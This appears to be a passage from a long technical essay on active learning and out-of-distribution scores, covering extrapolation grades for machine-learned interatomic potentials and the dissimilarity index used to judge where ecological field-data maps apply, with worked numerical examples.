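Molecular dynamics simulates the motion of atoms in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond. At each step, a program calculates the force on every atom and moves the atoms slightly. A quantum-mechanical method called density functional theory (DFT) can calculate these forces accurately by working out how the electrons spread around the atomic nuclei, but it is slow. In *Active Learning of Linearly Parametrized Interatomic Potentials*, Podryabinkin and Shapeev (2016) write that such methods are usually limited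 to hundreds of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds (a picosecond is 1,000 femtoseconds).

A machine-learned interatomic potential is a regression model that takes over most of this work. Its input is a configuration, meaning the positions of all the atoms, and it predicts their total energy. The forces follow from the energy, because the force on atom $i$ is the downhill slope of the energy as that atom moves:

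$$f_i = -\nabla_{x_i} E(x).$$

A label consists of the energy and forces that DFT gives for one configuration. Podryabinkin and Shapeev used a potential that is linear in its $m$ parameters:

$$E(x) = \theta_1 b_1(x) + \dots + \theta_m b_m(x).$$

The features $b_1$ to $b_m$ describe how each atom's neighbours within 5 ångströms (half a nanometre) are arranged, summed over all atoms. Training finds the values of $\theta$ that best reproduce the labels.

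### The extrapolation grade

It takes at least $m$ configurations to determine $m$ parameters from energies alone. Their features form a square matrix $A$ with one row per configuration. If the row $b(x^*)$ holds the features of a new configuration, then

$$C = b(x^*)\,A^{-1}$$

contains the $m$ numbers that rebuild the new row from the old ones:

$$b(x^*) = C_1\, b(x^{(1)}) + \dots + C_m\, b(x^{(m)}).$$

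Because the potential is linear in its features, the energies combine in the same way:

$$E(x^*) = C_1\, E(x^{(1)}) + \dots + C_m\, E(x^{(m)}).$$

Each prediction is thus a weighted sum of the energies of the training configurations. An error of 0.01 in an energy with a weight of 0.2 shifts the prediction by only 0.002, but with a weight of 30 it shifts the prediction by 0.3. The extrapolation grade is the largest of these weights, ignoring signs:

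$$\gamma(x^*) = \max_k |C_k|.$$

The grade is also the largest factor by which swapping the new configuration into the matrix $A$ can multiply the volume that the training configurations span in feature space. The determinant of $A$ measures this volume. Suppose the new configuration replaces configuration $k$. The new row is the weighted sum above, and a determinant is linear in each row, so the new determinant splits into $m$ terms. All but one of these terms contain the same row twice and are therefore zero. The remaining term is $C_k \det A$, so the swap multiplies the volume by $|C_k|$, and the grade is the largest $|C_k|$ over all possible swaps.

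The simulation therefore compares the grade with a threshold $\gamma_{\text{th}}$ of at least 1. If the grade is at or below the threshold, the simulation uses the prediction. If it is above, the program runs a DFT calculation, replaces the configuration that has the largest weight with the new one, and refits the potential.

Statisticians call the search for the largest determinant D-optimality. If all labels contain the same amount of random noise, a larger determinant means less joint uncertainty in the fitted parameters. Trying every possible training set would take far too long, so Podryabinkin and Shapeev used the existing MaxVol algorithm when they had many candidate rows. MaxVol starts from any $m$ rows, calculates the weights of all the candidates, swaps in the candidate with the largest weight, and repeats until no weight exceeds the threshold.

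Calculating a grade needs no label. It also takes little extra computation, because the potential has to compute the features of every configuration anyway, and the only other step is multiplying a row by a matrix.

### A potential with two features

Podryabinkin and Shapeev illustrate the method with a system that has a single coordinate $x$ between −4 and 4, and a potential $E(x) = \theta_1 x^2 + \theta_2 x^3$. Two parameters need two training points, and the determinant is largest for −4 and 4:

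$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 16 & -64 \\ 16 & 64 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \det A = 2048.$$

Multiplying $(x^2, x^3)$ by the inverse of $A$ gives the two weights:

$$C_1 = \frac{x^2}{32} - \frac{x^3}{128}, \qquad C_2 = \frac{x^2}{32} + \frac{x^3}{128}.$$

| $x$ | Weight of the point at −4 | Weight of the point at 4 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 1.76 | 1.76 |

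Replacing the point at 4 with the one at 5 raises the determinant from 2,048 to 3,600, a factor of 1.76. With a threshold of 1, the program would request this label. With a threshold of 2, it would wait until $x$ reached about 5.3, and with a threshold of 11, until about 10.

Poorly chosen training points can give a small determinant and make predictions sensitive to label errors. For example, points at 1 and 2 give a determinant of only 4, and the prediction at $x = 4$ is −32 times the label at 1 plus 12 times the label at 2. An error of 0.01 in the label at 1 would then change that prediction by 0.32.

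The grade measures how firmly the training data determine a prediction, assuming the formula has the right form. This differs from the distance to the nearest training point. Between −4 and 4, the point farthest from the training data is 0, but its grade is zero because both features are zero there. Every potential of this form therefore predicts an energy of zero at that point, whatever the labels are.

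The grade doesn't show whether the formula is wrong. The true energy in the example is $x^2 + x^3 e^{-x^2/2}$, and no combination of $x^2$ and $x^3$ can reproduce its second term. The potential fitted at −4 and 4 is therefore off by 1.08 at $x = 2$, where the grade is 0.19, and by only 0.04 at $x = 5$, where the grade is 1.76.

Labelling the two ends gives a fit that keeps the simulated particle from escaping, though it is less accurate in the middle, where the particle spends most of its time. The paper compares this with an ordinary least-squares fit to points drawn as often as they occur in a simulation. That fit has a lower typical error (0.25 compared with 0.46), but its curve, $0.93x^2 + 0.21x^3$, turns downwards below about $x = -3$ and then falls without limit. A simulated particle will occasionally cross that low barrier and never come back.

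### Lithium at constant temperature

For a realistic test, Podryabinkin and Shapeev simulated a crystal of 128 lithium atoms at 300 kelvin, using a potential with 100 parameters. The program calculated the grade at every step and paused to run a DFT calculation whenever the grade exceeded the threshold. The table gives the results after 100 picoseconds, with force errors in electronvolts per ångström. The root-mean-square (RMS) error is a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight.

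| Threshold | DFT calculations | RMS force error | Largest force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 1.01 | 3,168 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 1.1 | 1,958 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 11 avoided almost nine tenths of the quantum calculations and hardly changed the RMS error, but it more than doubled the largest error. Podryabinkin and Shapeev call this increase slight and recommend thresholds between 2 and 11. A threshold of 2 looks better than 11 here, since it avoids three quarters of the calculations without raising the largest error.

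The program requested most labels in the first few picoseconds. The grade also predicted the order of magnitude of the force error, but not much more. For 95 percent of configurations, the error in electronvolts per ångström was between 0.04 and 0.22 times the grade, a range of more than a factor of five.

Small average errors don't guarantee a stable simulation. In a test at lithium's melting temperature, the program stopped a run when any two atoms were less than 1.5 ångströms apart, which is impossibly close, and the failure time was the time by which half the runs had stopped. A potential with a fixed training set had a failure time of about 15 picoseconds. Labelling one configuration every 100 steps raised this to about 150 picoseconds and took 1,500 additional DFT calculations. Labelling by grade took about 50 additional calculations, only 5 of them in the first 150 picoseconds, and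 no failure occurred in 500,000 picoseconds.

Labeling at fixed intervals probably did badly because most of the labels went to configurations similar to those already in the training set, and because a dangerous configuration could develop and ruin the run between two labels.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The published method that inspired the fixed-interval baseline labelled every 30 steps and ran at a much lower temperature. Podryabinkin and Shapeev acknowledge that shorter intervals would make the baseline more reliable but require more quantum calculations. However, they helped the baseline by excluding its runs that failed in the first 5 picoseconds. They also call their own method "completely reliable", but a run without failures can't prove this. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, zero failures in 0.5 microseconds are compatible at 95 percent confidence with a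 failure time as short as 0.12 microseconds, which is still more than 700 times the baseline's.

Another test used a fixed pool of 24,000 configurations from DFT simulations at 300 kelvin. Podryabinkin and Shapeev compared a potential trained on the whole pool with potentials trained on either 100 random configurations or the 92 that MaxVol selected by comparing the surroundings of individual atoms.

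| Training set | RMS energy error (meV per atom) | Largest force error | Failure time at 300 K (ns) | Failure time at 450 K (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24,000 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 100 at random | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 92 selected | 0.23 | 0.09 | 3.84 | 0.16 |

The potential trained on the selected set had a slightly higher average energy error than the random baseline, but it stayed stable more than 20 times as long in simulation at 300 kelvin. It also stayed stable longer than the potential trained on all 24,000 configurations. In the full pool, thousands of ordinary configurations outweigh the few unusual ones in the fit. The selected potential still failed after a few nanoseconds, probably because a pool recorded at 300 kelvin lacks some configurations that a long simulation eventually reaches.

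### Melting the crystal

Podryabinkin and Shapeev also took a potential trained at 450 kelvin, with 100 crystalline configurations in its training set, and restarted the simulation at 900 kelvin. The crystal melted after about 200 femtoseconds, and the program selected most of the new configurations for labeling in the next 100 femtoseconds. The program had no information about the temperature. The grades rose because the atoms were now in arrangements unlike those in the training set.

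To measure the effect of the new labels, they fitted separate potentials to the configurations selected at each temperature and tested each potential at all three temperatures. The table shows the RMS force errors.

| Temperature of the training data | Error at 300 K | Error at 450 K | Error at 900 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 0.016 | 0.022 | 12.1 |
| 450 K | 0.017 | 0.020 | 11.7 |
| 900 K | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.062 |

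When the training data contained no liquid configurations, the predicted forces in the liquid were useless. Adding liquid configurations cut the error in the liquid by a factor of almost 200, but it roughly doubled the error on the crystal at 300 kelvin and raised it by about two thirds at 450 kelvin.

Machine-learning researchers use the term forgetting when a model retrained on new data gets worse at what it did well before. Here it has two possible causes. The swap rule drops an old configuration for every new one, and after the melting run only 24 of the 100 training configurations were still crystalline. The potential also has to describe two phases instead of one with the same 100 parameters. Keeping the old labels in the fit would help with the first cause and require no new DFT calculations, but the second requires a more flexible potential. The experiment doesn't show which cause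 matters more.

### Gaps that the simulation never reaches

*Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) reviews more than seventy studies of such loops. Shapeev co-invented the extrapolation grade, so he has some stake in the review's conclusions, but it discusses failures at length.

Practitioners often treat a grade above 1 as extrapolation and a grade above roughly 10 as a sign that the configuration is too extreme to trust even briefly. Researchers have also applied the method to systems far too large for DFT. Hodapp and Shapeev calculated a grade for each atom's surroundings in a tungsten crystal of several thousand atoms, cut out the unfamiliar pieces of about 100 atoms each, and ran DFT only on those. Training sets of 20 to 40 pieces were enough to calculate the stress needed to move a certain crystal defect. The result was 2.29 gigapascals,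 within the range of earlier DFT estimates (1.71 to 2.8).

FLARE, a program from 2020, instead uses as its score the uncertainty that its statistical model gives with every force. It needed 39 DFT calculations to model silver iodide well enough to reproduce the transition near 420 kelvin, above which silver moves quickly through the solid.

All these loops can label only configurations that occur in the simulation. In acetylacetone, a small organic molecule, a proton can jump from one oxygen atom to another. An ordinary simulation of 0.5 nanoseconds at 350 kelvin contained no such jump, so a loop running alongside it would never have labelled one. Kulichenko and colleagues added an artificial force that pushes the atoms towards configurations where a committee's predictions disagree, and counted 90 jumps in the same simulated time.

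Errors in a potential can also keep a simulation from reaching the configurations that would reveal them. Kang and colleagues tested potentials for 112 materials and found that those for about 9 percent of the materials got rare events wrong, despite tiny errors on the test data. In copper iodide, for example, the potential had no energy minimum for a defect that forms spontaneously in reality. A simulation with that potential is unlikely to settle in the defect, so the loop may never collect the labels that would correct the potential.

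### Fine-tuning a pretrained potential

Podryabinkin and Shapeev started with almost no training data. Many developers now start with a pretrained potential, a large neural network trained on DFT data for many kinds of materials, and fine-tune it on a small set of labels for the system they want to study. The loop then has to find gaps in training data that other people assembled.

A committee is expensive in this setting because every member needs its own fine-tuning run. Bi, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *Full-data accuracy with fewer labels...*, use a score that needs only one network. If $h(x)$ is the list of features in the network's last layer, the score is

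$$u(x) = h(x)^\top G^{-1} h(x), \qquad G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i)\,h(x_i)^\top + \varepsilon I,$$

where $x_1$ to $x_N$ are reference examples and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps $G$ invertible. This is close to a Mahalanobis score measured from zero instead of from the mean. It's also a relative of the extrapolation grade. For the two training points at −4 and 4, and without $\varepsilon$, it equals twice the sum of the squared weights, which gives 0.08 at $x = 2$ and 6.3 at $x = 5$.

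They tested the score on water and ice by fine-tuning MACE-MP-0, a widely used pretrained potential, with labels from a pool of 2,140 configurations. The table gives the small version's energy error in thousandths of an electronvolt (meV) per atom. Fine-tuning on all 3,955 training configurations gave an error of 0.89.

| New labels | Chosen at random | Chosen by the energy score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | about 6,550 | 5.4 |
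| 100 | 6.66 | 1.17 |

The large difference at 50 labels comes mostly from ice VIII, a dense form of ice that exists at high pressure. Before fine-tuning, the potential was already accurate for most of the water and ice, but its energies for ice VIII were very wrong. Ice VIII ranked highest by the score, while 50 random labels sometimes included too little of it, so the results of random choice varied widely between repeated runs. With 50 selected labels, the small version of MACE-MP-0 had a lower error than the medium version with 100 random labels, which had an error of 9.12.

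In a second experiment on the same data, Bi and colleagues trained a potential without any pretrained network. With 100 selected ice configurations, it came close to the accuracy of one trained on all 3,955. Their starting model had already used 1,000 labelled configurations of liquid water, so the comparison is about 1,100 labels against 3,955, a smaller saving than the order of magnitude they report. Selection still clearly beat random choice. On the hardest 1 percent of test configurations, the energy error with 100 selected labels was less than twice that of the full-data model, compared with about seven times for 100 random labels.

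Their most instructive case is a simulation of a battery electrolyte with more salt than water by weight. They used a pretrained potential whose training data came mostly from crystals. The simulation ran smoothly and the energy stayed within normal bounds, but one lithium ion was 0.53 ångströms from an oxygen atom instead of the normal 1.97. The pretraining data contain almost no lithium and oxygen atoms closer than about 1.5 ångströms, and at those shorter distances the potential had a false energy well about 45 electronvolts deep.

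Bi and colleagues fine-tuned on 10, 50 or 100 labelled random configurations from this simulation, with three runs at each size. The false contact remained in five of the nine runs. The usual check, force error on validation data, didn't reveal the problem. With 50 or 100 labels, the error was an acceptable 0.04 electronvolts per ångström, because the validation data came from the same faulty simulation as the training data.

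The score of the trapped lithium atoms did stand out. After conversion into units of force error, it reached about 10 electronvolts per ångström, compared with a median of 0.3 for all atoms, and this ranking needed no labels from the electrolyte. Bi and colleagues then ran eight rounds, each time labelling the 10 highest-scoring configurations and simulating again with the new potential. The false well had disappeared by the fourth round. After the eighth, the density was 1.705 grams per cubic centimetre, close to the measured 1.713. (To save time, the labels came from a more accurate pretrained potential rather than from DFT.)

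It's not clear how much of this success is due to the score. The random labels all came from the faulty simulation in one batch, while the selected ones came from a new simulation in every round. Choosing at random over eight rounds might have worked too, but the experiment didn't test that. Chepkasov and colleagues recommend comparisons that keep the starting model, training procedure and number of labels the same, which would show how much the score contributed.

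A check on the shortest distances, like the one in the lithium experiments, would also have found the false contact. But someone has to set a separate limit for each pair of elements, because the oxygen and hydrogen atoms within a water molecule are normally only about 1 ångström apart.

Fine-tuning brings back the problem of forgetting, and much more can now be lost. Developers counter it by mixing old data into the new training. Karimitari and colleagues, for instance, included 30,000 configurations from the pretraining data when they trained on a catalyst. Others freeze the lower layers of the network. Sometimes fine-tuning isn't worth doing. Chepkasov and colleagues describe a potential that its developers had fine-tuned on 127 metal–organic frameworks (porous crystals). In a later benchmark, it predicted the mechanical properties of such frameworks no better than the original potential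 did, and it was worse on inorganic compounds. It therefore makes sense to test the pretrained potential on the intended task before computing any labels.

### A loose link between score and error

In the lithium experiment at 300 kelvin, which involved one element in one phase, the grade followed the error fairly well. The relationship is much weaker across varied chemistry. Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, compared committee disagreement with error on 3.76 million molecules. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.229.

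They also used the committee's disagreement to sort predictions into reliable ones, with errors below 1.64 kilocalories per mole, and unreliable ones. This sorted 57.6 percent correctly, compared with the 60 percent that would have been correct if every prediction had been called reliable. A small classifier, trained on the potential's internal features to identify predictions with large errors, reached 71.6 percent. Its confidence was at least 90 percent for roughly one in four molecules, and it classified 93.2 percent of those correctly. Such a classifier has to be trained on predictions whose errors are known, so it can't be used before there are labels.

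Distances predict error no better than committees do. In *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) measured how far each structure's embedding lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Even on familiar kinds of materials, the rank correlation between this distance and the error was only 0.20 to 0.26, while small networks trained to estimate the uncertainty reached 0.41 to 0.64.

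Schmid and colleagues found that results on unfamiliar data depended heavily on the task. They used seven sets of molecules attached to surfaces. With the older of two pretrained potentials, distance scores correlated negatively with error on three of the seven sets. Structures with higher scores tended to have smaller errors there, so using the scores to decide what to label would be worse than choosing at random. With a potential and reference data that covered more materials, the correlation remained negative on only one set. Training the uncertainty estimators further on labelled examples from the hardest sets made the correlation positive there too. *Flexible Uncertainty Calibration for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials* (Ho, Ortner and Wang, 2025) also uses known errors to correct the scores.

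A score that correlates only weakly with error over a whole data set can still be useful for choosing what to label, because only the top of the ranking has to be right. On 1,646 configurations of water, Bi and colleagues checked how many of the 5 percent with the largest energy errors were also among the 5 percent with the highest scores. Their energy score found about 38 percent of them, 7.6 times as many as random choice would. Their force score found only 2.2 times as many as random choice would. The energy score also rises with the number of molecules in the simulated box, so some of its success may come from picking out the 39 largest boxes.

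### Active-learning bias and a win for random choice

A loop that looks for unusual configurations over-represents them in the training set. Nair and Foppa (2026), in *A critical examination of active learning workflows in materials science*, call the resulting distortion active-learning bias. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the training data, which is the right target only if those data are a random sample of the configurations the model will be used on. They trace the problem back to papers by MacKay in 1992 and Dasgupta in 2011.

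Suppose a pool contains 900 ordinary configurations and 100 distorted ones, and the loop labels 50 of each. Distorted configurations then make up half the training data but only a tenth of the pool. If the potential can't fit all the data, this imbalance will make it more accurate on the distorted configurations and less accurate on the ordinary ones.

In *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021), Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth proposed a correction that weights each example by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the example, each ordinary configuration would count 18 times (900/50) and each distorted one twice (100/50), which restores the proportions of the pool. The correction requires every configuration to have some chance of selection. A fixed threshold on the grade gives most configurations none, and weighting can't replace the missing examples, so a loop would have to choose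 some configurations at random to use the method. According to Nair and Foppa, nobody has systematically studied such corrections in materials science. They add that in large neural networks the bias sometimes helps by reducing overfitting, so correcting it may not always improve predictions.

They also report a recent case in which a potential trained on randomly chosen configurations was more accurate than one trained with active learning. The active learning loop had picked too many distorted, high-energy configurations, which systematically shifted the predicted energies and made the potential worse in the physically relevant region. Chepkasov and colleagues also mention this failure, but they cite Nair and Foppa for it, so both reviews describe the same case.

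*A practical guide to machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) adds to the evidence from lithium and ice that active learning can help. It describes a five-element alloy for which active learning gave lower errors than random selection with the same amount of data. Whether active learning helps probably depends on the kind of unusual configurations in the pool. Labelling ice VIII helped because it is a real structure, though rare in the data, and the test set contained it. Labelling a distorted structure that will never occur again would probably not help.

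A model can have a low average energy error and still perform poorly in a simulation. In the lithium pool test, random choice gave a slightly lower average energy error but did far worse on stability. Chepkasov and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a typical energy error of 0.008 electronvolts accompanied an error of 0.74 electronvolts in the barrier that an atom must cross to move through a material. A loop that stops when the average error is low could leave such a barrier badly wrong.

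One remedy is to screen candidates before ranking them. Nair and Foppa propose first removing configurations that are unphysical or would take too much computation. They then take the highest-scoring configurations, drop those that represent little of the pool, and choose a varied batch from the rest. Kang and colleagues instead lower the priority of configurations with very high predicted energies. With about 300 additional DFT calculations, they corrected both the copper iodide potential and another potential that had a false energy minimum.

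However, a screen based on predicted energy can fail because it relies on the potential that needs correcting. Before fine-tuning, the small MACE-MP-0 had an error of more than 70 electronvolts per atom for ice VIII. If its predicted energies were far too high, the screen would have discarded the configurations that most needed a label. Limits on the distances between atoms avoid this problem because they depend only on the atoms' positions.

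## Finding unsampled environments in maps made from field data

Ecologists measure soil carbon, biomass or the number of plant species at a limited set of field plots, because each new label requires someone to travel to the site. They then train a regression model to predict these measurements from satellite and climate data, such as temperature, rainfall and elevation. These inputs, called predictors, are available for every pixel of the map, so the model can map the whole area, including regions where nobody has taken a sample.

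Field plots usually cluster in a few places. *Quantifying spatial uncertainty to improve soil predictions in data-sparse regions* (2025) attributes this in soil science to past projects that sampled some areas heavily and neglected similar areas far away. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2021) give the example of a global map of soil nematodes (tiny worms) that shows predictions for central Africa and north-east Asia despite having no training data from either. The map's makers left out Antarctica, probably because any expert can tell that the model doesn't apply there. Other unsuitable places are harder to recognise, especially if each of their conditions appears in the training data but the combination doesn't.

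A region with no field plots is still represented in the training data if plots elsewhere have the same climate and terrain. But a mountain an hour's drive from a well-studied valley may have conditions that no plot has sampled. Meyer and Pebesma therefore measure distance between predictor values instead of in kilometres.

### The dissimilarity index

Their method gives every pixel an OOD score called the dissimilarity index:

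1. Scale each predictor by subtracting its mean over the training plots and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Multiply it by its importance in the model. One common measure of importance is how much the model's error grows when someone shuffles that predictor's values.
3. Find the distance from the pixel to the nearest training plot.
4. Divide by the average distance between all pairs of training plots.

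In symbols, with $w_j$ for the importance of predictor $j$,

$$x'_j = w_j\,\frac{x_j-\bar{x}_j}{\sigma_j}, \qquad DI(x) = \frac{\min_i \lVert x' - x'_i \rVert}{\bar d}.$$

An index of 0 means a plot has exactly the same predictor values as the pixel. An index above 1 means the pixel is farther from the nearest training plot than training plots are from each other on average. Step 2 serves the same purpose as Wu's coefficients in the first section, but it also works for models that have no coefficients.

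The threshold comes from cross-validation, which holds out one group of plots, called a fold, at a time. Each training plot gets an index of its own, using the nearest plot from a different fold. These values show how far from its training data the model had to predict during the test. The threshold is the largest of them after removing outliers:

$$T = \max\{DI_i : DI_i \le Q_{75} + 1.5\,(Q_{75}-Q_{25})\}.$$

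A quarter of the plots' indices lie below $Q_{25}$, and three quarters lie below $Q_{75}$. The area of applicability consists of all pixels with an index of at most $T$.

Meyer and Pebesma's software, an R package called CAST, calculates the threshold a little differently. In the 2024 source code, *R/trainDI.R*, the threshold is the outlier limit itself, unless the largest index is lower:

$$T = \min\{Q_{75} + 1.5\,(Q_{75}-Q_{25}),\ \max_i DI_i\}.$$

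The two rules agree when there are no outliers. But if five plots have indices of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the outlier limit is 0.45. The paper's rule then gives a threshold of 0.3 and the software's gives 0.45, so a pixel with an index of 0.4 is outside only under the paper's rule.

Older maps may use yet another rule. A preprint of the same paper (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the plots' indices, and the change log of CAST lists a new default in 2021 and fixes in 2023 and 2024. A second R package, *waywiser* (Mahoney, 2023), repeats the scaling for each fold so that held-out plots can't influence it, which gives slightly higher indices and thresholds. Anyone who publishes an area of applicability should therefore name the package and version.

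The area also depends on choices that don't affect some models' predictions. Many ecologists use a random forest, which averages the predictions of several hundred decision trees. Each tree sorts the plots into groups with questions such as "is it warmer than 12°C?" and predicts the average label of the group that a pixel falls into. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm doesn't change these groups or the predictions, but it changes the distances and can move the area's boundary considerably.

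### Four plots in two valleys

Suppose an ecologist has four plots, two in a cool valley at 8°C and two in a warm valley at 16°C. In each valley, one plot gets 600 millimetres of rain a year and the other gets 800. The standard deviations across the plots are 4.62°C and 115 millimetres. Each difference is divided by its standard deviation and multiplied by the variable's importance. If temperature has an importance of 3 and rainfall an importance of 1, a difference of 8°C becomes a distance of 5.20, and a difference of 200 millimetres becomes 1.73. The average distance over all six pairs of plots is 4.14.

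Random cross-validation ignores where the plots are. With four plots, the ecologist can hold out one at a time, so the nearest remaining plot is always the other one in the same valley. Each plot then has an index of 1.73/4.14, or 0.42. Spatial cross-validation holds out a whole valley at once, so the nearest remaining plot is in the other valley and the index rises to 5.20/4.14, or 1.26. Under each method, all four plots have the same index, so there are no outliers and the thresholds are 0.42 for random cross-validation and 1.26 for spatial.

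| New pixel | Distance to nearest plot | Index | Random folds (0.42) | Spatial folds (1.26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C, 600 mm | 1.30 | 0.31 | inside | inside |
| 12°C, 600 mm | 2.60 | 0.63 | outside | inside |
| 16°C, 1,200 mm | 3.46 | 0.84 | outside | inside |
| 28°C, 600 mm | 7.79 | 1.88 | outside | outside |

The third pixel gets 400 millimetres more rain than the wettest plot, but its index stays below 1 because rainfall has a low weight. That weight comes from plots with 600 to 800 millimetres of rain, so it's not much evidence that rainfall is still unimportant at 1,200 millimetres.

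### A small error for a small area

Spatial cross-validation gives a larger area of applicability but also a larger error, because predicting a plot is much harder when the training data include nothing from the same valley than when they include its neighbour.

Meyer and Pebesma measured both effects in a simulation with 50 clusters of 10 plots each, spread over Europe. They used climate data to calculate the quantity to be mapped, on a scale from 0 to 1, so they knew its true value in every pixel.

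| Cross-validation | Estimated RMS error | Area of applicability | True RMS error inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random folds | 0.019 | small | 0.022 |
| Whole clusters held out | 0.036 | much larger | 0.046 |

Both estimates are roughly right for their own areas, though the spatial estimate is more than a fifth too low. Reporting the error of 0.019 for the whole map would be a mistake.

Meyer, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models*, show with real plots how much the choice of cross-validation folds can change the estimated error. They predicted the number of plant species across South America from climate and elevation. Random cross-validation gave an RMS error of 24 species. They then chose folds so that the distances from held-out plots to training plots resembled the distances from the map's pixels to the plots, and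 the error was 33 species.

The choice of folds can also change which model an ecologist picks. Under random cross-validation, a model with 5 of the 11 predictors had almost the same error as the full model (24.3 and 24.2). With the distance-matched folds, the smaller model had the lower error (32.0 compared with 33.3). The extra predictors probably helped the full model identify clusters of plots but added little information about other places.

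If the plots are spread evenly or at random over the map, most pixels have a plot nearby, so spatial cross-validation with large held-out blocks tests the model on harder predictions than it will have to make. Ecologists need a random sample of the whole map to get an unbiased estimate of its error, but they rarely have one.

### What the index predicts about error

In their main test, Meyer and Pebesma simulated 972 mapping tasks in Europe. They combined 81 quantities with between 25 and 100 randomly placed plots and ran each combination three times. The true error of the random forests matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability, but was much larger outside it.

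In one of these tasks, which used 50 plots, the cross-validation error was 0.08. The true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. Over the whole map, the correlation between the index and the size of the error was 0.71, or 0.62 without the importance weights. The index was especially high in the Alps and on the west coast of Norway.

They also mapped the spread of predictions among the forest's 500 trees, a form of committee disagreement. The spread had a very different pattern, which didn't match the true error. The four plots help to explain why. Every split on temperature falls between 8 and 16°C, so each tree puts a pixel at 28°C in the same group as one at 16°C with the same rainfall and predicts the same value for both. The spread is therefore the same for both pixels, however hot the new place is.

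The correlation of 0.71 comes from a single task and includes pixels outside the area, where the errors are largest. Within the area, the index is less informative. Meyer and Pebesma also used the cross-validation errors to convert the index into an expected error for each pixel. Across all the tasks, these estimates explained on average only 21 percent of the variation in the true error.

The simulations also favoured the method because climate fully determined the mapped quantity, so most errors came from missing plots. Real soil carbon also depends on things that no climate layer records. If two valleys have the same climate but only one has been ploughed for centuries, the index would be near zero in both, and a model trained in one could still be badly wrong in the other. Meyer and Pebesma call the area of applicability a precondition for reliable predictions, not a guarantee.

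Like the estate agent's large houses, a pixel outside the area doesn't necessarily have a large error. The cross-validation error can't be used to estimate the error there, and the index doesn't provide another estimate.

### One plot in a hot region

Suppose the ecologist adds a fifth plot at 28°C with 600 millimetres of rain, keeps the weights at 3 and 1, and again holds out one plot at a time. The new plot has an index of 1.09, which counts as an outlier, so the threshold rises only from 0.42 to 0.45. But this one plot brings every pixel with 600 millimetres of rain and a temperature between about 23 and 33°C inside the area of applicability. If the plot is on unusual soil, or someone wrote down the wrong value, the predictions for the entire hot region will be wrong.

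Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, propose also counting the training plots within the threshold distance of each pixel, again dividing distances by the average distance. This count, the local point density, is zero for pixels outside the area.

| Pixel | Index | Local point density |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C, 700 mm | 0.43 | 4 |
| 26°C, 600 mm | 0.18 | 1 |

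The density shows that the second pixel's prediction depends on a single plot, while the first pixel lies between four plots. The index alone makes the second pixel look much better covered.

Schumacher and colleagues compared the index and the density in simulations of Europe with 100 plots. They used each measure to estimate the error at different levels of coverage and checked the estimates against the true errors. With randomly placed plots, estimates based on the index explained 57 percent of the variation in the true errors, and those based on the density explained 74 percent. With clustered plots, the figures were 40 and 71 percent. Inside the area, pixels with few similar plots had errors above the cross-validation error, and pixels with many had errors well below it. In some places, however, the estimates based on the density were much too high. One similar plot can be enough for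 an accurate prediction where the measurements contain little noise and the quantity changes slowly.

They also calculated both measures for the South American species map, this time with 703 plots. The western Amazon looked well covered because its indices were low, but each pixel there had few similar plots. An ecologist using only the area of applicability would have no reason to sample more plots there.

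### Choosing new field sites

A map gives active learning a complete pool of candidate plots, because the predictors are known for every pixel. An ecologist can therefore calculate how a new plot would change the index before anyone travels there. Meyer and Pebesma point out that this takes little computation because it needs only the predictors and their weights. Experts can set the weights by hand, so the method can help choose a project's first plots, before there is a model.

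Meyer and Pebesma suggest placing new plots so that the area of applicability grows, but this goal can be misleading. Before the ecologist added the fifth plot, the pixel with 12°C and 600 millimetres was outside the area for random folds, with an index of 0.63 and a threshold of 0.42. Afterwards the pixel is inside, with an index of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.45, although the new plot is 16°C warmer and provides no information about it. The extreme plot raised the standard deviation of temperature from 4.6 to 8.2°C, which makes all other temperature differences smaller when they are standardised.

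To avoid this, the ecologist can keep the old scaling, weights and threshold while comparing candidate sites. The hot plot then covers pixels between about 25 and 31°C at 600 millimetres and changes nothing in the valleys. It also makes sense to count how many pixels each candidate would cover, and to place several plots in regions like the western Amazon where the density is low.

The benefit for accuracy is still a conjecture in this work. Meyer and Pebesma recommend their measure for planning field campaigns, as do Schumacher and colleagues, but neither paper adds plots and measures how the error changes. The simulations show lower errors where there are more similar plots, but they compare different places on one map, not the same map before and after sampling. Recent users have also applied the index for other purposes. *Geospatial embeddings detect old-growth forests but buffered spatial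 validation narrows their advantage* (2026), for instance, uses it to show where in the Carpathian Mountains a model for recognising old forests should work.

A direct test would need a random baseline and a separate random sample of the map, so the ecologist would have to pay for some field trips to places that no score would have selected. Cross-validation can't replace that sample, because when the ecologist holds out the plot at 28°C, the model has to predict it from plots at 16°C or cooler. The estimated error may therefore rise even if the finished map has improved.

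## New alloys in the Materials Project database

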